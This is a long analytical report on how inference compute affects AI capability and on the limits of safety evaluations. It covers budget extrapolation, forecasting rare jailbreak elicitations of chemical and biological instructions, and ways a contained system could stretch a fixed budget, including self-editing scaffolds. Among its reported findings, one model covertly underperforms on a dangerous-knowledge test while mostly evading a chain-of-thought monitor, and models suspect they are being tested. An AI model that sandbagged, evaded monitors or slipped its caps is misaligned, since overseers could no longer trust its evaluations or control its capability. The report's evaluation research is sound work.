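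Tillman proposes two measures of how well a system extrapolates. The ceiling is the multiple of N at which performance stops rising, so a system that improves up to 20N has a ceiling of 20. The slope compares the gains beyond N with the earlier trend. If f is a curve fitted to performance below N, the slope at a larger budget x is the number p for which

performance at x = f(N) + p × [f(x) − f(N)].

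For example, if a model gains 10 points for each tenfold increase in compute and scores 50% at N, the old trend predicts 60% at 10N. If the model actually scores 55%, the slope is 0.5. A slope of 1 means the training length makes no difference, and a slope of 0 means extra compute doesn't raise the score. The slope depends on the choice of f. If f is a straight line, it predicts scores above 100% near the top of a benchmark, so the slope would fall there even if the model used its extra compute well.

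Tillman says that early reasoning models such as o1 and R1 stopped improving once their reasoning reached about the lengths used in training, and that developers have only begun to master extrapolation beyond those lengths in the past year, perhaps only in some domains. R1-Zero fits the first claim, since its accuracy jumped as soon as DeepSeek allowed longer answers in training. The study *e3*, first released in 2025, also found that most existing reasoning models did not extrapolate.

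*E3* (Setlur et al., 2026) describes training a small model, with 1.7 billion parameters, to propose a solution, check it and try another before committing to an answer. The training rewarded longer searches indirectly, by using wrong attempts as negative examples, and raised the difficulty of the problems together with the token budget. The model kept improving up to twice its training budget. If the maximum budget is close to N, that is a ceiling of about 2, far below the thousandfold to millionfold ceilings that Tillman considers possible.

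Outsiders cannot easily check whether commercial models do better, because developers don't publish how much compute they use per task in training. A model that still improves at 50 million tokens may be extrapolating, or its developer may have trained it on tasks that long. Scaffolds could also make extrapolation easier. In AISI's main experiment, agents could use at most 16,000 reasoning tokens in each call, and context compaction kept the history short. Late parts of such a run look much like early ones, so the model can work for far longer in total without facing an unusually long text. Tillman expects better context management and larger teams of agents to raise both the ceiling and the slope.

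### Do plateaus persist or recede?

Ruiloba Portilla also grouped models by the half-year in which they were released, found diminishing returns in every period, and concluded from this that a given amount of training sets an upper limit on the gains from inference. But Tillman expects many systems to have no fixed ceiling. AISI's tests seem to support Tillman's view, since every model was still improving at the largest budget on TerminalBench and the capture-the-flag tasks.

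Part of the disagreement comes from how people use the term "diminishing returns". If performance rises in a straight line on a logarithmic compute axis, each equal gain requires multiplying compute by the same factor, so returns diminish even though performance keeps improving. Performance has plateaued only if the line is flat.

The data also differ. AISI followed individual models as they used more tokens, while Ruiloba Portilla's curves pool many models, with each point showing a model at its typical token use. A model may use many tokens because it is bad at the task, which lowers the right-hand end of the curve. The pooled curve can therefore flatten or fall even if every model in it would improve with a larger token budget.

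Scores also plateau when a benchmark is nearly solved. METR (2026) suggests measuring reliability in "nines", as −log₁₀(1 − p), where p is the chance of success. Going from 90% to 95% and going from 95% to 97.5% both halve the error rate, so each adds about 0.3 nines, although the second gain is half as large in percentage points. A curve that bends when plotted in percentages can therefore be straight when plotted in nines. Ruiloba Portilla's slopes for AIME fell steadily over time, as one would expect when successive models start closer to a perfect score. The slopes on the other benchmarks rose and fell without a clear trend.

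However, pooling and score ceilings cannot explain every plateau, because some also appear in individual models. All the models AISI tested levelled off early on HealthBench, far below a perfect score. Humanity's Last Exam is the most useful comparison, since both analyses used it. Ruiloba Portilla's pooled curves flatten on this benchmark. McFadyen and colleagues found that none of their models levelled off before 64,000 tokens per question, but most did before 5 million. Feedback can move this plateau, since Opus 4.6 was already still improving at the cap, and Opus 4 was too when the agents were told whether each answer was right.

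Some of that movement reflects repeated guessing, since any correct submission counted as a success. On Humanity's Last Exam, agents needed 12 or 13 submissions to get 90% of the benefit from resubmitting, compared with three on FrontierMath.

Rising curves can also mislead because some tasks simply take more tokens to finish. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* notes that spending on inference may rise because models take on larger tasks, or because they spend more relative to what a person would cost for the same task. AISI offers the first as an explanation for its smooth curves, since each increase in the budget brings another group of longer tasks within range. A programming agent that needs 8 million tokens to read, edit and test a large codebase will fail at 5 million however well it reasons. Its success at 10 million is not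 evidence that 100 million would help with a problem that is too hard for it.

Researchers can separate these effects by varying the inference budget on a single task. METR mentions that OpenAI did this for the Erdős unit-distance problem in geometry, reporting the chance of a solution at different amounts of inference. METR also warns against treating intermediate results from one long run as equivalent to results from separate runs with smaller budgets. An agent that expects to work for a week may plan differently from one that expects to work for a day.

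The evidence suggests that plateaus persist on questions a model must answer from what it knows, and recede on tasks where it can act and test the result. Even Ruiloba Portilla found that the budget at which scores peaked generally grew over time, except on the long-document test. But those peaks moved because of new training. METR argues that newer models tend to reach some scores that earlier ones could hardly have reached at any cost. On FrontierMath, McFadyen and colleagues estimated that the newest model was 63 percentage points more likely than the oldest to have a problem of average difficulty within reach, with no clear change in the tokens needed per solution. The estimate rests on 12 problems, but it fits the pattern on the hacking tasks.

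### Does reinforcement learning add new abilities?

Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, proposed a limit set by pretraining. They compared base models with reasoning models made from them by reinforcement learning. The reasoning models did better with one attempt per problem, but with many attempts, often dozens or hundreds, the base models caught up and then solved more problems. They concluded that reinforcement learning mostly made the models more likely to produce solutions the base models could already find, and sometimes made them lose others.

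For example, suppose a base model solves one problem in 10% of attempts and another in 0.5%. Reinforcement learning raises the first rate to 80% but lowers the second to zero. With one attempt per problem, average accuracy rises from about 5% to 40%. With a thousand attempts per problem, the base model almost certainly solves both, while the trained model can solve only the first.

If this were always true, enough samples from the base model would reveal everything that later training could bring out. One objection is that the comparison usually counts correct final answers, and with hundreds of attempts some of those are lucky guesses. Longer or better-designed training can also change the result. *ProRL* (Liu et al., 2025) reports that prolonged reinforcement learning let a small model solve problems that its base model could not solve in any number of attempts. The 1.7-billion-parameter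 model that Setlur et al. trained to search within its chain of thought also had better coverage than its base model. Both results come from small models, which may have had more room to improve.

For a bound on capability, whether an ability is practical to find by sampling matters more than whether it is strictly new. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes a 200-step proof about once in 1.4 billion attempts. If training raises the rate to 99% per step, about one attempt in seven succeeds. The base model could in principle have produced the same proof, but no tester would have seen it. Sampling a base model can therefore underestimate what further training could achieve, even if Yue and colleagues are right about where the abilities come from.

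### Errors on long tasks

The same multiplication of small risks could limit agents. In *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), Ord proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of a task, measured in the time the task takes a person. Its chance of completing a task of length t is then

2^(−t/h),

where h, the half-life, is the length of task it completes half the time. With a half-life of ten hours, the agent has an 80% success rate on tasks of about 3.2 hours and a 99% success rate on tasks of about nine minutes. Ord found that this simple model fitted METR's early data on software tasks fairly well. The success rate of people fell more slowly as tasks got longer, possibly because they are better at correcting their mistakes.

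If the model holds, repeating whole attempts is a very inefficient way to complete long tasks. An agent with a ten-hour half-life completes an 80-hour task once in 256 attempts, or more than 20,000 hours of work. With a reliable check every ten hours, it could repeat only the stages that failed and finish in about 160 hours. An agent can avoid much of the exponential growth in work as tasks get longer, but only if something can detect errors before the end, such as tests it runs as it goes.

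Existing data do not settle how well agents correct their mistakes. AISI found that the tokens needed for a task grow roughly as a power of the time a human needs, which is much slower than exponential growth. But it used only the successful run with the fewest tokens for each task and left out the failures. Even an agent that never corrected a mistake would occasionally finish a long task without making one, and that run's token count would not show how many other runs had failed. AISI also found longer time horizons at larger token budgets, which is more encouraging, but part of that gain comes from runs that the smaller budget had cut off. A direct test would give agents more tokens than they need and measure whether their success rate still halves each time the task gets longer by one half-life.

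### Training a model for heavy inference

The exchange rates so far describe models that already exist. A developer who expects to use a lot of inference can train a different model from the start. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, asked what the best choice would be. For N parameters, D tokens of training data and k attempts per problem, they looked for the highest coverage that satisfied two budgets:

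6ND ≤ training budget, and 2Nk ≤ inference budget.

A smaller model can learn from more data within the training budget and make more attempts within the inference budget. The inference budget here is the total compute for one token position across all attempts.

The researchers fitted their formulas to 106 models with between 5 million and 901 million parameters, including 21 they had trained on far more data than the Chinchilla recipe recommends. With both budgets equal, small models with extra training data had better coverage than Chinchilla-style models on all eight tasks. On LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage, the best small model scored 49.9% with 37 million parameters, about 3,100 training tokens per parameter and 27 attempts. The best Chinchilla-style model scored 27.3% with 455 million parameters, about 21 tokens per parameter and two attempts. Further training on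 particular tasks reduced the advantage of small models but did not remove it.

The models were tiny and the tasks simple, and some of the winning scores were very low, such as 1.2% against 0.22% on science questions. The comparison also measures coverage, so the advantage would shrink without a good way to recognise correct answers. But the arithmetic behind the comparison applies at any size, and developers already train this way to make their models cheaper to run. Google trained Gemma 2 9B on 8 trillion tokens, or about 890 tokens per parameter. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that, relative to the Chinchilla recipe, the number of parameters a model uses per token has been halving about every 15 months.

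Training compute alone does not determine how much inference can add. Two models trained with 10²⁵ FLOP can differ several-fold in size, and the smaller one can generate several times as many tokens on the same inference budget. However, Ruiloba Portilla cites work by Huang and colleagues, who found a size below which a model fails to learn rare and complex tasks even with unlimited data, because more common tasks take up its capacity. Each attempt by such a model at those tasks has almost no chance of success, so extra attempts would achieve very little.

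## Can a test at a small budget predict results at a larger one?

A safety claim requires an upper bound on capability that holds at every inference budget a user could obtain, and nobody can test them all. If a model's score was still rising when the test ended, that score is only a lower bound on what the model can do with more inference.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a report on the model's tests and safeguards, concludes that Astra had reached OpenAI's Critical threshold for hacking but not its High threshold for AI self-improvement. Working attacks on real software support the conclusion about hacking. The conclusion about self-improvement rests partly on a debugging test where Astra scored 78%, below OpenAI's threshold. But OpenAI calls its evaluations a lower bound and notes that longer runs or other scaffolds could bring out more capability.

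The result of one of the hacking tests depended on when the test stopped. OpenAI's experts gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser and asked it to find and exploit unknown flaws without their help. Its first working attack took 29 hours, so a tester who stopped after a day would have recorded a failure. That attack was on a version that turned out to lack some of the protections in the public release, and adapting the attack to the public release took another 12 hours.

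Developers can sometimes calculate an upper bound on one source of error. Astra refused many questions in OpenAI's biology tests, which could make its scores understate its capability, so OpenAI also calculated scores that count every refusal as correct. On a test of correcting laboratory protocols, this raised the score from 41.4% to 45.4%, still below the threshold of 54%. Refusals therefore don't explain why Astra fell short, but a larger budget or a better scaffold might still have raised the score.

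A small change in scaffold can greatly change a model's score. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* reports Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules the agent must work out for itself. Astra scored 62.7% when the software discarded its reasoning after every move and 99.9% when it could keep that reasoning. A tester who only raised the budget in the standard set-up could easily have missed this improvement.

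### What a run of failures rules out

For repeated attempts at one task, statistics can provide an upper bound. Suppose that each attempt succeeds with the same probability p, that the attempts are independent, and that all n of them fail. The chance of this is (1 − p)^n. At the usual 95% confidence level, the tester rejects any p for which that chance is below 5%. The largest p that remains is

p_max = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

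After 100 failures, p could still be as high as 2.95%. By the coverage formula, a model with that success rate would almost certainly succeed at least once in 1,000 attempts, because its chance of failing every time is 0.05¹⁰, or about one in ten trillion.

To keep the chance of any success in 1,000 attempts below 5%, (1 − p)^1000 has to be at least 0.95. This means that p can be at most about one in 19,500. The number of failed trials needed to establish such a low rate is

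n = 1,000 × ln 0.05 / ln 0.95 ≈ 58,400.

The tester therefore needs about 58 failures for every attempt the user might make. At $10 per run, the average cost in AISI's hacking tests, a user would pay $10,000 for 1,000 attempts, and the tester would pay $584,000 to rule out success.

The upper bound is a worst case, not an estimate of the success rate. Two people who see the same 100 failures can disagree about whether the model will succeed at least once in the next 1,000 attempts. Someone who initially thought every success rate between 0 and 100% was equally likely should now put the chance at 91%. Someone who initially gave even odds that the model couldn't do the task at all, and otherwise thought every success rate equally likely, should put it below 1%. The test has too few attempts to settle their disagreement, so a developer who relies on the lower figure is relying mostly on a prior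 belief about the model.

These calculations also depend heavily on all attempts being alike. A tester who tries 100 different tasks once each learns the approximate average success rate, which can obscure one easy task. If the model solves one task half the time and can't solve the other 99, there is a 50% chance that the tester sees no successes. An attacker who chose the right task would probably succeed within two or three attempts.

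Attackers can also change their prompts after a failure, so later attempts may be more likely to work. The chance of success, p, depends on the length of each attempt too. Astra's browser attack took 29 hours, so 58,400 attempts of one hour each might all have failed.

For a test to predict results, the model must also behave in the test as it does in use. Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are two versions of one model with different safeguards. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), they said more often than any other recent Claude model that they suspected they were being tested. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

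A larger sample doesn't help if a model deliberately underperforms. OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, and its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read its chain of thought flagged fewer than 11% of the questions Astra had deliberately got wrong. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that tried to underperform covertly. This kind of monitoring therefore can't confirm that Astra did its best in its other tests, though the experiment doesn't show that it held back in them.

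### Forecasting from near misses

A tester can learn more from each failure by measuring how likely a success was. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, did this for prompts that try to get dangerous information from a model. They measured each prompt's elicitation probability, which is the chance that one sampled answer shows the unwanted behaviour. Most of these probabilities are tiny, but a few prompts are much more effective than the rest, and much of the risk in a large deployment comes from them. The forecast works like this:

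1. Draw a random sample of prompts, for instance 1,000, and measure the elicitation probability of each.
2. Take the ten prompts with the highest probabilities.
3. Convert each probability p into a score, −log(−log p), and fit a straight line to the scores against the logarithm of n, where the prompt is in the top 1/n of the sample.
4. Extend the line to a larger n to forecast the most effective prompt among n prompts.

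The straight line comes from extreme-value theory, the mathematics of the largest values in big samples. Under fairly general conditions, these extremes follow one of three families of distributions, and Jones and colleagues assume the one called Gumbel. In terms of the probabilities themselves, the line means that

−log p_n = C × n^(−b),

where p_n is the elicitation probability that one prompt in n reaches, and C and b are constants.

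Suppose one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability p of at least one in a million, and one in 1,000 has a p of at least one in 10,000. Going from 100 prompts to 1,000 then lowers −log₁₀ p for the best prompt by a third, from 6 to 4. If each further tenfold increase in the number of prompts also lowers it by a third, it reaches 2.67 at 10,000 prompts and 1.78 at 100,000. The best of 100,000 prompts would elicit the behavior about once in 60 tries. A tester who had sampled one answer to each of the first 1,000 prompts would almost certainly have seen nothing wrong.

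Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological substances, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models of both. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast how effective the most effective prompt would be among 10,000 to 90,000. On average, the forecasts missed by 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, although 72% of them were within a factor of ten. A simpler method, which fitted a log-normal curve to the whole sample, missed by 2.4 orders of magnitude. Forecasts improved with larger samples, and 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten when the researchers used 900 prompts to forecast 90,000.

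The Gumbel method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the log-normal curve. Its forecasts are useful for deciding which problems to fix before release. But a 34% error rate is far too high for an upper bound that should fail at most 5% of the time, so a developer would have to add a wide safety margin.

The forecasts depend on only ten prompts, so they can change a lot from one sample to another. The method also assumes that users' prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts and that attackers don't adapt. Extending it to agents would be difficult. In most of their experiments, Jones and colleagues calculated the probability of a particular harmful text they had written in advance, which takes only one pass through the network. For a long hacking task, the tester doesn't know which sequences of actions would work, so estimating a one-in-a-million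 chance would require something like a million full runs.

Schaeffer and colleagues' method of forecasting coverage predicts the exponent of the curve as accurately as fitting the curve directly, with two to four orders of magnitude less inference. It is weakest on tasks that the model never solves in the sample. Suppose that a model easily solves 70 of 100 tasks and fails all ten attempts at each of the other 30. If each of those attempts had a 0.1% chance of success, there is a 74% chance that all 300 would fail. Coverage with 10,000 attempts per task would then be almost 100%, but it would stay at 70% if the model can't do those 30 tasks at all.

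The tester can improve the forecast by spending the remaining budget on the unsolved tasks. With 100 attempts at each, a model with a 0.1% success rate would have about a 9.5% chance of solving a given task at least once.

A third method forecasts the highest score that a reward model will give to any of N answers. Li, Qian and Mou (2026), in *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search*, assume that the upper tail of these scores follows a normal distribution, even if the rest has an irregular shape. They take the highest-scoring answers in a small sample, work out the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the normal curve whose tail fits them, and predict a best score of

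μ + σ × E(N),

where E(N) is the expected maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution. E(N) is about 2.5 for 100 draws and 3.9 for 10,000. If the fitted curve has a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, the expected best score rises from 75 with 100 answers to almost 89 with 10,000.

Li and colleagues prove that the error is at most proportional to √(log N / m) for a sample of m answers, plus a term that quickly vanishes as N grows. Raising N from a thousand to a million increases this bound by about 41%. Long extrapolations appear to add little error because the assumption already fixes the shape of the tail beyond the sample. The theorem doesn't give a numerical error for a particular test because its constants depend on the distribution of rewards.

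The evidence for the assumption is a set of 5,000 rewards for each of two partial solutions that a small Llama model wrote to an AIME problem. The upper tails of both sets fit a normal curve closely. But if one answer in 100,000 contains an insight that earns a far higher score, a sample of 1,000 answers would miss it 99% of the time, and nothing in the fitted tail would reveal it. The verifier can also give a high reward by mistake, in which case even an accurate forecast of the score doesn't predict correct answers.

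All three methods forecast the effect of more attempts of the same kind. They can't predict a skill that appears only in longer attempts. An agent that needs 20 hours to understand a program before attacking it will fail after one, two and four hours alike. Partial credit can give some warning. On ExploitBench, a test of turning known browser flaws into attacks, OpenAI records 16 milestones, from reaching the faulty code to taking full control. A model that reaches more of them with each increase in budget is probably approaching success. ExploitGym, a larger test of the same kind, gives credit only for a complete attack.

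### Projecting to a state's budget

In *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, the abstract of a 2026 talk, Noam Brown argues that single scores obscure trends that matter for safety. Safety tests typically cost less than $100, while a state could spend $10 million, so he wants evaluators to plot performance against compute and project the curve to the larger budget. He also proposes that developers update their preparedness frameworks, the policies that link capability thresholds to safeguards, to account for realistic use with large budgets.

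OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) both list a price of $40 per million output tokens for the companies' leading models. At that price, $100 buys 2.5 million output tokens and $10 million buys 250 billion. Agents can process many more tokens in total for the same money, because OpenAI charges 40 cents per million tokens for text the model has recently processed.

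A projection across five orders of magnitude is very uncertain even if the curve stays straight. Suppose a hypothetical model scores 10% at $1 a task, 15% at $10 and 20% at $100, with each score measured on a fresh random sample of 100 tasks. A straight line through these points reaches 45% at $10 million a task, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 14% to 76% because small errors in the slope grow with every tenfold increase. If the tester also measures scores at $1,000 and $10,000 and they lie on the same line, the interval narrows to between 32% and 58%, but the total cost of the tests rises from about $11,000 to $1.1 million.

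Using the same tasks at every budget would reduce the random error. Neither remedy accounts for a change in the trend after the last measured point, where the model might plateau or begin to solve a new group of long tasks. For a safety claim, the upper end of the projected range matters more than the central projection, and in this example it is above 50% even after the expensive tests.

A state could instead use the $10 million to employ a team of human experts for years, so the model's added danger is the difference between what it achieves with the money and what the experts would achieve with it.

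Brown also argues that expensive tests can show what ordinary users will soon be able to do and give society time to prepare, since a capability that costs $1 million today might cost $100 next year. That would be a 10,000-fold fall in a year, which is probably faster than recent progress. OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra beat GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of professional work, at less than a third of the cost, about eleven weeks after the older model's release. If costs fell threefold every eleven weeks, they would fall roughly 180-fold in a year. This estimate rests on one comparison, on a benchmark the seller chose, and prices for particular capabilities may fall faster or slower.

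More money can't fully solve the problem of predicting what a model will do on a long run. Brown imagines a model that can hold a trillion tokens of context and works for months. He argues that the only way to be sure what it would do after a month is to run it for a month. Running 30 copies for a day each wouldn't show this, because none of them would be acting on four weeks of accumulated notes, plans and mistakes.

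Faster hardware helps somewhat. Anthropic offers a mode that generates tokens up to 2.5 times as fast at twice the price, which could shorten a month's work to 12 days if generating tokens were the only bottleneck. Programs, experiments and replies from people would take as long as before.

Some projects already use more agent time than the longest tests. OpenAI allowed Astra up to 64 subagents in its 29-hour browser test, for a total of at most 77 agent-days. TechRadar's *‘It feels like working with another staff-level engineer’* describes an Anthropic engineer's project in which more than 1,000 Fable 5.2 agents spent eight days building an operating system. If the agents worked throughout, the project took over 8,000 agent-days, about a hundred times the browser test's maximum.

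### What developers disclose and what the rules require

In its GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI follows part of Brown's advice. For ExploitGym, it reports success as a function of output tokens. It capped tokens but not time, and its description of the test doesn't give the cap, so readers can't tell from it how far the measurements extend. For jailbreaks, OpenAI reports how often the model resists all n attacks, which shows how its protection weakens with more attempts. On SRE-Bench, a test of analysing programs without their source code, it counts the tokens from all four attempts together. Astra solved 99.2% of the tasks within four attempts, compared with 68.7% for its predecessor, and used about a quarter as many output tokens.

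The self-improvement tests have tighter limits. In PostTrainBench Lite, an agent has to improve a small language model on a given task. OpenAI gives it one graphics processor and five hours, half the time allowed in the full version. Failure under these conditions is weak evidence about what the model could do with a research laboratory's resources.

In the GPT-6.2 card's description of the same test, as quoted by thezvi, OpenAI mentions a fixed budget of time and compute but doesn't give an amount. GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model OpenAI has released that meets the company's High threshold for self-improvement, so the size of these budgets now matters in practice.

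Some products use more inference compute than the versions their developers tested. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, it did not rerun its safety tests for the Pro setting, which adds parallel computation, because it considered the ordinary model's results strong proxies. For GPT-5.5, according to 4o4-ai, OpenAI tested the Pro setting separately "in certain cases", where the extra computation could materially change the risk or the safeguards required. To choose those cases, a developer has to predict the larger budget's effect before measuring it.

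Digital Applied (2026) reports that Anthropic's coding results for Claude Fable 5 used maximum effort and were averaged over five trials. On FrontierCode Diamond, a set of hard programming tasks, the score rose from about 11.5% at low effort to 30.9% at maximum. But an average over five trials understates what a user could achieve with five attempts and a way to recognise a working program.

In Anthropic's biology trials of Claude Mythos 5.2, according to thezvi, teams of experts had 16 hours to complete a demanding scenario with the model's help. Graders estimated that reproducing the results without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for the results of similar trials with Claude Opus 5.5. The trials measure how much the model speeds up experts over two working days, but a state programme could let its experts use the model for months.

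Google DeepMind discloses less on its public safety page. It states that its leading models undergo rigorous evaluations but gives no budget for them. The report featured on the page is for Gemini 3 Pro, not Gemini 4.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act, is close in principle to Brown's proposal. It asks developers to draw out a model's capabilities as well as relevant attackers could, including by adjusting inference-time compute, and to give evaluators enough compute for long and repeated runs. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for developers, also lists adequate resources among its standards for evaluations. The Code sets no minimum in tokens, FLOP or money, so a developer who considers only amateur attackers could justify a budget of a few hundred dollars, while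 one who considers states would have to account for budgets of millions.

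## Can a contained system raise its own capability within a fixed budget?

An inference cap limits how much computation a system can use, but not how well the system uses it. If a system learns to solve the same problems with a quarter of the tokens, it can use the rest on harder problems without changing its operator's bill.

The effective budget takes this into account. It is the inference budget multiplied by how efficiently the system uses it, relative to a baseline. In AISI's hacking tests, the leading models had a time horizon of about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens. Suppose one of them becomes four times as efficient. Under the same cap, its effective budget is then 10 million tokens. If the horizon grows as the budget to the power 0.65, as AISI's figures suggest, then

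new horizon = 2 hours × 4^0.65 ≈ 2 hours × 2.46 ≈ 4.9 hours.

The horizon becomes about 2.5 times as long, or between 2.1 and 2.9 times if we allow for the rounding in AISI's figures.

This calculation assumes that the efficiency gain is the same for short and long tasks, although a method that saves tokens on exam questions may do nothing for a day-long attack. It also assumes that the model's results still improve with budget. A model whose results have stopped improving would finish sooner but solve nothing new. Finally, it assumes that finding the improvement uses none of the budget. If the system uses half its budget to find the fourfold gain, the remaining half is equivalent to twice the original budget, and the horizon grows only 1.6 times. If the search takes three-quarters of the budget, the system gains nothing on that task. But if it can keep the improvement, it needs to search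 only once and benefits on every later task.

### What the system must be allowed to do

A system can use its budget better within one task, carry improvements from task to task, or change its own weights. Each requires different permissions.

| Kind of improvement | What the system must be able to do | How long the improvement lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Better use of the budget within a task | Decide how long to reason, when to stop and which tools to use, and sometimes run programs it has written | Until the task ends |
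| Carrying improvements between tasks | Store notes, programs or changes to its scaffold where later runs can read them | Until someone deletes the stored files |
| Changing the weights | Run training on its own parameters and then work with the new ones | Until someone restores the old parameters |

An operator can prevent improvements from carrying over by wiping all storage after each task, and can prevent changes to the weights by giving the system no way to write to them. Improvement within a task is much harder to prevent, because any model that reasons before answering partly determines how its tokens are used.

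### Deciding how long to think and when to stop

Fixed rules for using a budget can waste most of it. In one test in *AgentTTS* (2025), a Llama model with three billion parameters answered questions that require facts from several articles. It scored 66% with one sample per question, 78% with ten, and 76% with ninety. A system that stopped at ten would use a ninth of the tokens with no loss of accuracy. In *AgentTTS*, a language-model agent searches for such settings by trial and error.

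Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Improving LLMs*, had an agent write the spending rules themselves. Each rule is a program that manages many chains of thought on the same problem. It can start a new chain, extend one by 500 tokens, check what answer a chain currently favours, drop a chain, or stop and answer. The search for a good rule worked like this:

1. The researchers recorded 128 solutions to each problem from each of four small Qwen3 models, along with the answer each solution favoured at every 500-token mark.
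2. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, wrote a rule.
3. The software replayed the recorded solutions under that rule to measure its accuracy and token use, without running the Qwen models again.
4. Claude Code read the scores and a log of the rule's decisions, then wrote a better rule. It did this for five rounds.

On two mathematics competitions that the search had not used, the best rule matched the average accuracy of majority voting over 64 solutions (45.3% against 45.2%) with 69.5% fewer tokens, an efficiency gain of about 3.3 times. However, voting over 64 solutions is a wasteful baseline. An older, human-designed method, which draws solutions one at a time and stops when enough of them agree, averaged 45.1% with about 507,000 tokens per problem. The new rule used about 331,000, so its gain over that method is only about 1.5 times. If that gain carried over to agent tasks, it would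 lengthen the time horizon by about a third.

The search took 160 minutes and cost $39.90. The $39.90 seems to exclude the recorded solutions, which would have taken roughly 230 million tokens for the 30 problems in the search. The new rule uses about 176,000 fewer tokens per problem than the older method, so it would need to run on about 1,300 problems to save as many tokens as the recorded solutions took.

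Claude Code is much more capable than the Qwen models it was helping, so this is one system improving another. A contained model could try the same on its own chains of thought if it could record them and had a set of problems with known answers.

The largest published gains of this kind in ordinary products come from letting a model keep its earlier reasoning. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the benchmark's standard software discarded the model's reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves once the history grew too long. As a result, GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out each game again on every turn. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old history instead of deleting it, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, using a sixth of the output tokens.

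The same change lifted GPT-6 Astra to its near-perfect score on the benchmark. ARC Prize, which organises the benchmark, reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that the change also cut the cost of the test at maximum effort from about $26,100 to about $17,300. On the games Astra solved in both set-ups at a given effort level, it used 49% fewer tokens in total when it could keep its reasoning.

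Engineers turned these settings on, so neither result shows a model improving itself, but both show how much of a budget can go to repeated work. Written notes might not recover all of the loss. The standard software already let Astra carry notes forward, and Astra filled them with its own compact shorthand for objects, rules and plans, but it still did far worse than with its full reasoning.

### Writing programs that replace reasoning

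A model can also save tokens by writing a program to do work it would otherwise do in its chain of thought. Suppose a puzzle has a million possible positions. At ten tokens per position, the model would need ten million tokens to consider them all. A search program might take a thousand tokens to write and a few seconds to run on an ordinary processor.

ARC Prize saw Astra do this when it gave the model a place to run code. For each game, Astra wrote tools such as programs to read the board, simulate the rules and plan moves. In a maze game with guards, it began with a maze solver, then added programs to handle combat, predict the guards' patrols and check its predictions against what happened. For longer games it built small libraries. ARC Prize does not say how many tokens these tools saved.

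How much a system gains by writing and running a program depends on the task. A program can search a maze whose rules are known, but it can't easily replace the judgement needed to choose a research question. When a program can do the task, a cap on the model's tokens leaves most of the computation uncounted. The system needs only permission to run code, which nearly every programming agent has.

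### Keeping notes and skills for later tasks

If the system can also save what it writes, it can start the next task from that saved work. Ordinary products already do some of this within long jobs. OpenAI says that in Codex, its programming product, Astra can keep notes as its context window fills up, whereas earlier models repeatedly compressed their history and could lose details such as why a fix had failed.

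Memory also uses part of the budget. *SWE-Exp* (2025) describes a programming agent that stores lessons from earlier bug fixes and looks up relevant ones for each new bug. It used an average of 203,300 tokens per bug, compared with 189,100 for a similar system without the memory. It also cost 13 cents per bug instead of 12 and took about a quarter longer to run. Under a tight cap, the lessons have to help more than the extra 7% or so of tokens would if used another way.

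A growing store of skills can also become less useful. *SCAFFOLD* (2026) compares several agents that work on websites and save successful routines for reuse. Agents that simply added each routine to a list stopped improving after about two rounds, because the list became cluttered. The *SCAFFOLD* agent merges duplicate skills and builds complex skills from simpler ones, and it was still improving in the fifth and last round. By then it reused 64% of its skills, compared with about 21% without the merging. But this system also trains its model on its own successes between rounds, so its longer run of gains doesn't show what a skill library can do for a model with fixed weights.

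### Designing its own scaffold

The most ambitious way to carry improvements forward is for an agent to rewrite the software around it. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, built a system in which a programming agent edits its own code while the model inside it stays frozen. The agent started with two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. Each of 80 rounds went as follows:

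1. The system picks an agent from an archive of all earlier versions, favouring those that scored well and have few descendants.
2. That agent reads the logs of its own failures and proposes a change to its code.
3. It makes the change, which creates a new agent.
4. The system tests the new agent on programming tasks and adds it to the archive if it can still edit code.

The archive lets the search return to a version that looked mediocre at first but led to better ones. Two of the best agent's ancestors scored lower than their parents.

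*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) developed this approach further with GPT-6 Astra. The system evolves a code reviewer alongside the programming agent. The reviewer grades the agent's work during the search, and a new reviewer replaces the old one only if it is better at telling known good patches from known bad ones. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved with the original scaffold and with the best one each search found. Zhang and colleagues ran their search with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then tested the best scaffold on two other models. Iacob and colleagues ran theirs with the programming agent at low effort, then tested the best scaffold at higher effort.

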